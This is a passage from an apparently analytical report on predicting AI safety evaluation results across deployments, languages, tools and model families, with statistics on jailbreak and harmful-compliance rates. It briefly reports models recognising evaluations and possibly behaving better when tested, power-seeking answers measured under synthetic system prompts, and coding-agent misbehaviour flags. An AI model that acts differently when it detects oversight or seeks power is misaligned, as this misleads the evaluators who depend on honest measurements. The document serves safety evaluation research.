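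The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes, which the baseline can't do, and this is better evidence in its favour. Over the three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5. For harmful content it was right on 12 of 13, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Three of that test's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist content from any of the models.

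The baseline's errors also suggest how large σ_δ should be for a model and its successor in the same product. At such low rates, the logarithm of a rate is almost equal to its logit. On the log scale, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's real rates is 0.76, though some of this is sampling error, especially in the rarest categories. If σ_δ is 0.76 and the predecessor's rate is 10 per 100,000, the 95% range for the successor is about 2 to 44 per 100,000. The simulation's typical error on the log scale is 0.87, or 0.56 without calculator hacking.

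An evaluator could also combine the two forecasts by multiplying the predecessor's real rate by the change that the simulation predicts. For hate, GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8 and its simulated rate was 14.3, while GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 25.1. The combined forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3, or 31, which is closer to the real rate of 39 than either forecast alone. Across the nine categories of harmful content that have all the necessary figures, the median error is a factor of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for the baseline. Nine categories are too few to prove much, and this calculation uses hindsight. But there is good reason to expect an improvement, since a flaw in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. ODYSSEY's clinicians had the same advantage because they compared effects, not failure rates.

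### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because users have changed what they ask. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with two comparisons. First, they ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and compared the resulting behaviour rates with its rates in real use. The requests were the same, so any gap came from the environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' messages with its replies to messages from GPT-5.2's users, so that only the requests differed. The two errors multiply, so an overestimate from one can partly cancel an underestimate from the other.

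The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered fairly little. But these were successive models in one product, with much the same users, so the result is weak evidence about moving a general chatbot into a hospital.

A harder test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also picked which of two models would have the higher rate only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator without access to private conversations could still use WildChat to make a rough forecast.

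OpenAI has since improved the environment. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's simulated and real rates differed by a median factor of 1.2, a difference mostly consistent with chance. This comparison used GPT-5.5's own conversations, so it tests the environment rather than a forecast. The method had changed so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April.

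In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant change from GPT-5.5. Most of the gap between the two estimates presumably comes from changes in the measurement. An analyst who used the April figure to forecast the July figure would be too high by a factor of about 6.5, even if an expert had correctly judged the two models to be nearly identical.

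Rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, in the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within a deployment than the average rate changed from one model to the next. In the categories with the largest changes, the difference between models was bigger. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so the drift doesn't come only from users. For many categories, even a perfect judgement of how similar two models are would not remove this weekly variation from the forecast. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

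### Tests that a model can recognise

Moving from a test to real use is itself a change of setting. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of a model's work came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use, in which case even an unlimited number of test prompts would give the wrong rate. An evaluator who uses a conventional safety test to predict behaviour in deployment needs to allow for this difference, and an expert on the model's architecture or training data may have little idea how large it is.

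### New tools and scaffolds

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on what the tools return. An evaluator can't just run an unreleased agent on live systems, since it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

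They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions.

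Those sessions all came from one company's programmers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later warned that, for its alignment tests as a whole, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Scaffolds raise a related problem, which *Agent Evaluation Reliability* helps to quantify. Its statistical model gives each AI model a general ability, each scaffold a general effect and each combination of the two an effect of its own, all on the logit scale. If σ_A is the standard deviation of the scaffold effects and σ_MA that of the combination effects, then moving one AI model between two scaffolds has a difference spread given by

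σ_δ² = 2σ_A² + 2σ_MA²,

leaving aside variation between tasks. An analyst can remove most of the first term by looking at other AI models that evaluators have run under both scaffolds. The second term is specific to the combination, so other models' results don't reveal it.

The second term seems to be large on some benchmarks. The study measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had a reliability of at least 0.935 on all nine benchmarks. Rankings of models alone had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841, with the lowest on the website tasks of OnlineMind2Web. Adding unlimited tasks would raise that lowest figure only to 0.153. These estimates are rough, because most benchmarks had just two scaffolds and none had more than three. Still, a longer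 test under the old scaffold would do little to improve a forecast for the new one.

### New languages

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent the same harmful requests to six models in ten languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to 200 requests sent without jailbreaks in five of the languages.

| Model | English | German | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
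|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.0 | 13.5 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 13.5 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 |

A model's English results are of very little use for predicting its Telugu results. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1-8B both gave unsafe replies to 6% of the English requests, but in Telugu the rates were 2.5% and 50%. Across the six models, the rate rose by an average of 1.5 logits from English to Telugu, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Based on these figures, a seventh model known only to have a 10% rate in English could have a Telugu rate anywhere from 2% to 92%.

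An expert could narrow that range considerably. The four open models all became much less safe in Telugu, by 1.8 to 3.3 logits, and the two proprietary ones did not. If the seventh model were open, the range based on the other open models would be roughly 25% to 83%. It would still be wide, but its centre would be much higher than 10%. The assumption that δ has a mean of zero, which ODYSSEY's statisticians could make at little cost, would be badly wrong here. (The split between open and proprietary models is also easy to see with the results in hand, and six models are a small sample.)

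Some of the variation may come from the grader. Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o to label replies as safe, unsafe or invalid, and reported only the share labelled unsafe. A model that answers incoherently in some language may therefore look safer than one that answers well. Native speakers checked samples of the labels in nine of the ten languages and found reasonable agreement.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

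Millions of people may use a deployed model, so failures that no test has produced can still occur. OpenAI says that deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

A harmful request that a model refuses in a test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1-8B. When the model replied once to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but when it replied 10,000 times to each, 74% got at least one. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to get around the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

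Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such small probabilities to predict failures in a much larger deployment. For each test request, they estimated the probability that a single reply would show the behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

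−ln Q(n) = C n^(−c),

and estimate the constants C and c from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. With ten times as many requests, the exponent (ignoring the minus sign) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. An exponent of 1.78 means a probability of about 1.7%, so a behaviour that looked practically impossible in a test of 1,000 requests would be a real possibility in a deployment of 100,000.

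Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most evaluations are more precise, but a conventional test with no failures would give hardly any forecast.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also applies the method to new settings. A language model wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer under each one. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands, with an average error of 5 percentage points. When no prompt in the sample raised the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 percentage points.

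These forecasts need no judgement about which prompts are alike, because the tested and untested prompts came from the same generator and were therefore exchangeable. The method depends on that exchangeability. Jones and colleagues studied deployments with more requests than the test, but not with different kinds of requests. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may take it into new settings. If a hospital's system prompt is unlike anything in the sample, the extrapolation has no clear basis.

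### What an expert would have to judge

A single question about how similar two settings are would combine several differences that have little to do with one another. An expert could instead give a separate spread for each one. If the differences are independent, their variances add:

σ_δ² = σ_requests² + σ_tools² + σ_language² + σ_time² + σ_test²,

where the last term covers the difference between how the model behaves in a test and in use. The largest term dominates. If language contributes 1.6 and each of the others 0.4, the total is 1.8. Removing all four of the others would reduce it only to 1.6, while a test in the new language would reduce it to 0.8.

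An evaluator who has the model can often run such a test with little effort, by translating 200 prompts or replaying old conversations long before the deployment begins. Expert judgement is more useful for things that nobody can try in advance, such as what a hospital's patients will ask or how attackers will respond to a new tool. Experts would need to give the direction of the expected change as well as its spread, since a new language or more powerful tools may be much more likely to raise a rate than to lower it. Neither approach covers very rare failures, because two settings can have the same average rate and very different worst cases.

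## Whether AI systems that look alike behave alike

An expert judging an untested model can usually find out its developer, family, approximate size, training method and release date. Pooling on these features works only if models that share them get similar evaluation results.

The hierarchical model shows how similar the results have to be. Suppose a model's true value is the sum of an overall mean, an amount that its whole family shares, with standard deviation σ_F, and an amount of its own, with standard deviation σ_W. The total spread is then τ = √(σ_F² + σ_W²), and the similarity of two relatives is

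k = σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_W²),

which is the share of the variation that lies between families. If evaluators have tested enough relatives to know the family's average exactly, the prediction for a new member has a standard deviation of τ√(1 − k). Family membership therefore has to account for three quarters of the variation before it halves the range.

Much of the evidence concerns whether two models fail on the same items, but pooling attack success rates requires only that their rates be similar. Two models can each comply with 20% of harmful prompts without complying with any of the same ones.

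### A provider's name against a few prompts

Helm and colleagues, who ran the gemma experiment with 100 system prompts, also tested how well a provider's name predicts a model's attack success rate. They collected answers from 82 models from 24 providers, and 79 of the models had answers complete enough to use for prediction. In each of 200 trials, they used 50 randomly chosen models as sources and predicted the attack success rates of the other 29. The baseline prediction for each of the 29 was the average rate of its provider's source models, or of all the source models if its provider had none.

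Their own method resembles the one that compares models by their stored answers, except that every model gets the same m prompts. If r_ij is the list of numbers that represents model i's answer to prompt j, the distance between models i and i′ is

D_ii′ = √( (1/m) Σ_j |r_ij − r_i′j|² ).

The method makes a prediction from the nearest models on a map built from these distances, then takes a weighted average of that prediction and the target's own success rate on the m prompts. The target's own rate got 17% of the weight on average with one prompt and 84% with 50, much as the shrinkage weight grows with test length.

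With five prompts, the combined estimate was more accurate than the provider average. When answers were graded by searching for refusal phrases, one prompt was enough. Knowing the provider helped somewhat, since the provider average was harder to beat than the average of all models, but it helped less than having five answers from the model itself and a map on which to place them.

The baseline is cruder than an expert's judgment would be. Half of the 24 providers have only one model in the collection, so the baseline predicts the overall average for those models. It also gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as much weight as o3-mini when predicting o4-mini, which an expert would not do.

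Training method may be a better guide to how a model behaves than provider. Helm and colleagues found that the models on the map fitted best into three clusters, though the separation was weak. One held 67 of the 82 models. Another held 12, many of them reasoning models, from NVIDIA, Qwen, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others. The last held Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Inflection 3 and GLM-5, which come from different companies and rarely complied with harmful prompts.

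The usual cues can't separate the 100 gemma configurations, so an expert could compare them only by the wording of their system prompts. Helm and colleagues did better than guessing when they used the configurations' answers to pick out the most susceptible quarter. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect result scores 1, they scored 0.73 with ten prompts per configuration and 0.86 with fifty. For the 79 different models, the scores were 0.84 and 0.94.

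Sharing a provider didn't help with choosing a defence either. The defence was an example of a refusal, placed before each harmful prompt. Helm and colleagues found the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models, then tried these on other models. An example chosen for one model cut the attack success rate of another from the same provider by 28.6 points, about the same as an example chosen for a random model. An example chosen for the nearest model on the map cut it by 32.7 points. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, however, the nearest model's example did better than the same-provider example by less than a point.

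### Distillation and family labels

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It can give a model behaviors from outside its family, and the developer may not disclose that they used it.

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how 18 models use tools with how Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It focuses on choices the task leaves open. A tool counts as optional if some, but not all, of the models that completed the task used it. In one exchange request, for example, Claude first looked the customer up by email address, while GPT-5 went straight to name and postcode. Two further measures cover the order in which models habitually call tools, such as checking a record after changing it, and how they reuse one tool's output in another. A language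 model also rated how similar the wording was, from 1 to 5.

| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning on) | Optional tools | Order of calls | Reuse of outputs | Average | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning off) | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (reasoning on) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
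| Kimi-K2 (reasoning off) | 70.2% | 73.3% | 90.4% | 77.9% | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, resembled Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did on two of the three tool measures. The margins were small, and Opus was ahead on the average and on wording. Switching off Kimi-K2's reasoning lowered its agreement with Sonnet on optional tools by 12 points, more than the gap between Opus and GPT-5.

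Yang and colleagues also tested distillation from a known teacher by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work. On the average tool measure, the model's similarity to Claude rose from 59% to 72%, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not the teacher, fell from 64% to 59%. By comparison, they put the usual gap between related and unrelated models at 5.9 points. That figure comes from only three pairs and one sample of 50 tasks. In the main comparison, which used more tasks, the similarity of Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.5 was 83% instead of 87%, so the choice of tasks alone can move the result by several points.

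These measures capture habits, so Kimi-K2's evaluation results need not be close to Claude's. The measures also don't prove that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. The accusation comes from a competitor, but if true, it would help explain the resemblance.

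Other models may also be related in ways that aren't public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company has publicly stated a connection, so an expert relying on published facts would have treated the two models as unrelated, and an analyst would have counted near-copies as independent sources.

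### Alike on one property, unlike on another

Capability tests tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. If two models are judged about equally capable in one subject, that judgement should therefore hold fairly well in others.

Knowing a model's provider may help predict its particular strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension in benchmark scores, much smaller than general capability. Models at one end, typically Claude models, are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. But this dimension was only just distinguishable from noise.

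Safety results don't track capability in the same way, and one safety result doesn't always predict another. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Llama-3.3-70B each refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts, but DeepSeek complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones and Llama with 4.4%. An expert who had seen only the refusal rates on harmless prompts could reasonably have judged the two models similar.

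Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones was −0.03. Without Airavata-7B, which refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones, it is roughly −0.4. That fits better with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore probably go too far in concluding that a model's refusals of harmless prompts are essentially useless for predicting its vulnerability. Still, a correlation of −0.4 would narrow a prediction's standard deviation by only about 8%.

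### How families change over time

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 10,000 questions from 13 benchmarks to 32 models from six families, released between 2019 and 2026. They converted the answers to lists of numbers and averaged the distance between each pair of models' answers over all the questions. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family. About 5 would be expected by chance, so models from the same family do tend to answer alike.

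A model's family may also be getting less informative. Models released later tended to be closer to models from other families, with a correlation of about −0.5 between release date and distance. GPT-2 probably accounts for part of this trend, because it is more than three years older than any other model in the set and very different from all of them. But several recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models had their nearest neighbour in another family.

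If model families come to behave more alike, σ_F shrinks. When σ_F equals σ_W, two models from the same family have a similarity of 0.5, and halving σ_F lowers it to 0.2. Convergence would make it safer to pool across all models but would make knowing a model's family less useful. An expert whose experience comes from older models could easily give family too much weight.

Behavior can also change abruptly within a model family. In Qiao and colleagues' data, Qwen-2.5-72B was far from every other model, including later Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas's results on OR-Bench show similar jumps within families whose behavior otherwise seems fairly steady.

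| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Complied with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.1% | 15.7% |

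Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that these tendencies are stable within families across generations and sizes. This is roughly true, since all nine Llama and Qwen models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful prompts, and both DeepSeek models complied with more than 15%. But Llama's cautiousness with harmless prompts had almost disappeared by version 3.3, though that model is also much larger than the others. Between Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, compliance with harmful prompts fell by a factor of 13. The formal test of stability compared three generations each of Llama and Qwen on another benchmark, ToxiGen, and didn't reach statistical significance (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

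### Measures of similarity that disagree

Whether two models count as similar also depends on the measure used. Qiao and colleagues tried two other measures on the same answers. One gives more weight to questions where the amount of disagreement varies most from one pair of models to another, and with it 17 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family. The other ignores which answer belongs to which question and compares only the overall shape of each model's set of answers, and with it the number fell to 14. Changing the software that converts answers to numbers mattered less. With the original measure, between 19 and 22 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family, depending on the software.

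Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between their tool-use and wording measures, so a model that sounds like Claude may use tools quite differently. The sample included only 16 models from outside Anthropic, so the true correlation could be much higher or close to zero.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) checked which kind of similarity predicts shared failures. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) that of answers x and y joined together, the distance between them is

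[ C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two answers with many patterns in common compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the characters of each answer shuffled, and removed whatever the shuffled versions could explain. The remaining similarity reflects how the models order and structure their text, rather than just its length or mix of characters. Tieman and Markou interpret this as evidence of how similarly two models generate answers, though they can't observe the generation process.

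They also measured how much more often than chance each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose text differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors, even though they rank pairs of models much as differences in structure do (a correlation of 0.79). After controlling for structure, larger differences in meaning predicted slightly more shared errors.

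The effect is small. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks, and the correlation weakened to −0.11 when Tieman and Markou used a stronger AI model to measure meaning. The effect can still be useful for combining models. When Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models with diverse text structure and let each group answer by majority vote, the groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen without regard to structure.

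An expert asked how similar two models are might compare the meaning or style of their outputs, their training, or their likely mistakes. Two experts could therefore give different answers without disagreeing about any fact. Asking experts for a range for the target's score, as ODYSSEY's interviewers did for a treatment effect, removes that ambiguity.

### The case for relying on family resemblance

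Differences between model families persist across generations. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested jailbreaks on leading models that accept both text and images, and found that model families ranked the same on safety as in the previous generation. Every family had become safer, but gaps between them remained. An expert who used the old ranking to predict the new one would have been right.

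Models from the same family also tend to make the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared the right and wrong answers of 17 models that handle images and text, and found an average correlation of 0.67 for pairs in the same family and 0.53 for other pairs. When an algorithm grouped the models by their mistakes alone, the groups partly matched the families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Such features and the models' accuracy together explained 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement, depending on the dataset.

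An expert can use all of these cues together and learn which ones matter for a given test. The expert can also use them when the model itself is unavailable. Sending a model five prompts, as Helm and colleagues do, is an easy alternative to relying on its provider's name, but it can't be done before the developer has finished training the model.

Errors in judging similarity also matter less when the decision is coarse. Someone who had seen the result for either DeepSeek model in the OR-Bench table would have done well to test DeepSeek first. For successive versions of one product, assuming nothing changes was about as accurate overall as OpenAI's simulation.

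### The case against

Models from the same family can behave very differently if their later training differs. DeepSeek-R1-32B and the Qwen-2.5-32B in the table both descend from the same Qwen base model. Qwen trained it to follow instructions, while DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Qwen's version complied with none of OR-Bench's harmful prompts and DeepSeek's with 15.7%, a gap of more than 3 logits. An expert who judged similarity by shared ancestry would therefore have used a model that complied with no harmful prompts to predict the results of one of the least safe models in the table. Judging similarity by which company did the later training would have worked better here, but that rule isn't dependable either, since removing a developer's other models had no clear effect on BenchPress's predictions.

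Even identically trained models differ in ways that no expert could foresee. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three small models for each of 25 sets of training data. The three differed only in the random seed of the main training run, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its data. They then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

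| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Share of one model's highly effective prompts that are also highly effective on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and data | 0.984 | 75% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

Two models from separate runs on the same data were hardly more alike than two models trained on different data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most successful against both models in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data, compared with 67% of pairs from one run. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with its original seed on different hardware, the correlation was still only 0.844. Tiny numerical differences during training seem enough to change which attacks work, and an expert could not predict those changes however much the developer disclosed.

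This is discouraging for an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular jailbreak will work on an untested model, but less so for one who wants to estimate the overall success rate. The prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on another model trained separately on the same data, so the broad level of risk carried over even though the details changed.

The training data accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' overall rates, though the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. The training run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. If a family consists of models with the same data, k is 0.49, and knowing the family average perfectly would reduce the standard deviation of a prediction by only 29%. Commercial families differ in much more than their data, including their safety training, which was the same for all 150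 models here. Family membership could therefore account for a larger share of the variation among commercial models.

The absolute size of the differences is easier to carry over. A single model's overall rate was typically 3.4 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data. Near the models' average rate of 53%, this corresponds to a difference spread σ_δ of about 0.2 between two separate runs on the same data. In the earlier example of models A and B, a σ_δ of 0.2 gave a prediction worth about 160 prompts, so chance in training doesn't by itself make pooling useless. But related models in practice also differ in data, size and safety training, and the typical difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was 0.76. Chang and colleagues' largest models have only a billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less from run to run. Until someone shows that they do, an expert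 who sets σ_δ well below 0.2 for two separately trained models is assuming they are more alike than models that shared data, architecture and safety training turned out to be.

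## Whether experts judge similarity consistently and accurately

The proposed method would fail if experts couldn't tell which AI models behave alike, even if some reliably do. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that there is a fixed fact about how similar two things are.

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is empty until someone names the respect in which they are alike. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if any class of things counts as a property, then in a world of n things every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, and no pair is more alike than any other. Some properties have to count for more than others, and which ones depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in, for example, a pilot compares bags by weight, while a passenger compares them by destination and owner.

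Goodman also imagined three glasses, two of colourless liquid and one of red. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with a drop of dye. An expert who compares AI models by visible features can make the same mistake, for instance by assuming that the Qwen and DeepSeek models that share a base model are about equally safe, when their safety differs widely.

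Experiments from the 1970s show how easily judgements of similarity move. Psychologists described each object by its features and modelled the judged similarity of a to b as

s(a, b) = γ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and γ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. People tend to attend more to the object they are asked about than to the one they compare it with. This makes α larger than β, so swapping the two objects can change the judged similarity. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the sentence "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Across 21 pairs of countries, students also gave higher similarity ratings when the less prominent country came first.

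Questions about an untested AI model usually follow this order, comparing an unfamiliar new model to a well-known tested one. If AI experts share the students' habit, they will overrate the similarity, and the prior will be too narrow. A similarity matrix also can't represent the asymmetry, because k_ij and k_ji must be equal.

Similarity judgments also depend on the other items on the list. When students chose the country most like Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary, apparently because Norway and Sweden now formed a natural pair. Judgments can also depend on whether people are asked which pair is more similar or which is more different. Given West and East Germany as one pair and Ceylon and Nepal as the other, most students in both groups chose the Germanys, though one group was asked about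 similarity and the other about difference.

ODYSSEY's interviewers asked for a range for a treatment effect instead of a similarity rating, which avoided much of this trouble. An AI evaluator can likewise ask about model B's attack success rate, as long as the question specifies the test, the grader and the system prompt.

Goodman's answer to this kind of reply was that once someone names the shared property, the word "similar" adds nothing. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the proposal, because an expert who gives a range for B's rate is making a forecast that an evaluator can check against the result. Even when the question is precise, though, the expert still has to decide which features of the two models matter.

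### Agreement, repeatability and accuracy

Experts can agree with one another, and each can give the same answer twice, without being right. Suppose that expert e, on occasion t, gives a central forecast x_et for a target whose true value is θ. One can split the forecast into

x_et = θ + B + E_e + O_et,

where B is an error that all the experts share, E_e is expert e's own lasting tendency to go high or low, and O_et is whatever varies from one occasion to the next. An expert's answers are repeatable if O_et is small. Experts agree if E_e is small as well. They are accurate only if B is also small, and neither agreement nor repeatability reveals anything about B.

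If E_e and O_et are independent, average zero and have standard deviations σ_E and σ_O, the average forecast of n experts has an expected squared error of

B² + (σ_E² + σ_O²) / n.

Suppose thirteen experts all judge similarity by a model's ancestry and miss a change in its safety training, so that their shared error B is −1 on the logit scale. With σ_E at 0.3 and σ_O at 0.2, the expected squared error is 1.01, and a larger panel could remove only 0.01 of that. The experts would agree closely on a rate of about 10% when the true rate was 23%, and would do so again if asked a month later.

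### Asking the same experts twice

Researchers who elicit priors seldom check whether the answers are repeatable. Of 33 studies in one medical review, only two formally tested reliability. In one study that did check, twelve specialists in pulmonary hypertension estimated patients' chances of surviving three years with and without the drug warfarin by placing stickers, each worth 5% probability, along a scale. When they repeated the exercise, the intraclass correlation was very high, at 0.93. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences rather than changes between occasions.

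Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues (2017), in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, used the sticker method to ask four behavioural scientists how strongly IQ correlates with school performance at a Dutch special school, for pupils with autism and for pupils with other diagnoses. This question is closer to the one AI experts would face, because the entries of a similarity matrix are also correlations.

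The scientists also answered a plainer check question. If someone picked two pupils at random a hundred times, how often would the one with the higher IQ also be doing better at school? An answer of x times implies a correlation of

r = sin( π (x/100 − 1/2) ),

so 50 means no correlation and 75 means a correlation of 0.71. An AI evaluator could adapt the question by picking two safety tests at random and asking how often models A and B would both do better, relative to other models, on the same one.

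Within a single 40-minute session, the two methods gave answers that differed by 0.10 on average. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues consider this difference small, and it was small enough for their purpose. For pooling, an error of 0.10 matters more when the similarity is high. If the source is measured perfectly, the prediction's standard deviation is 60% of τ at a similarity of 0.8 and 44% at 0.9.

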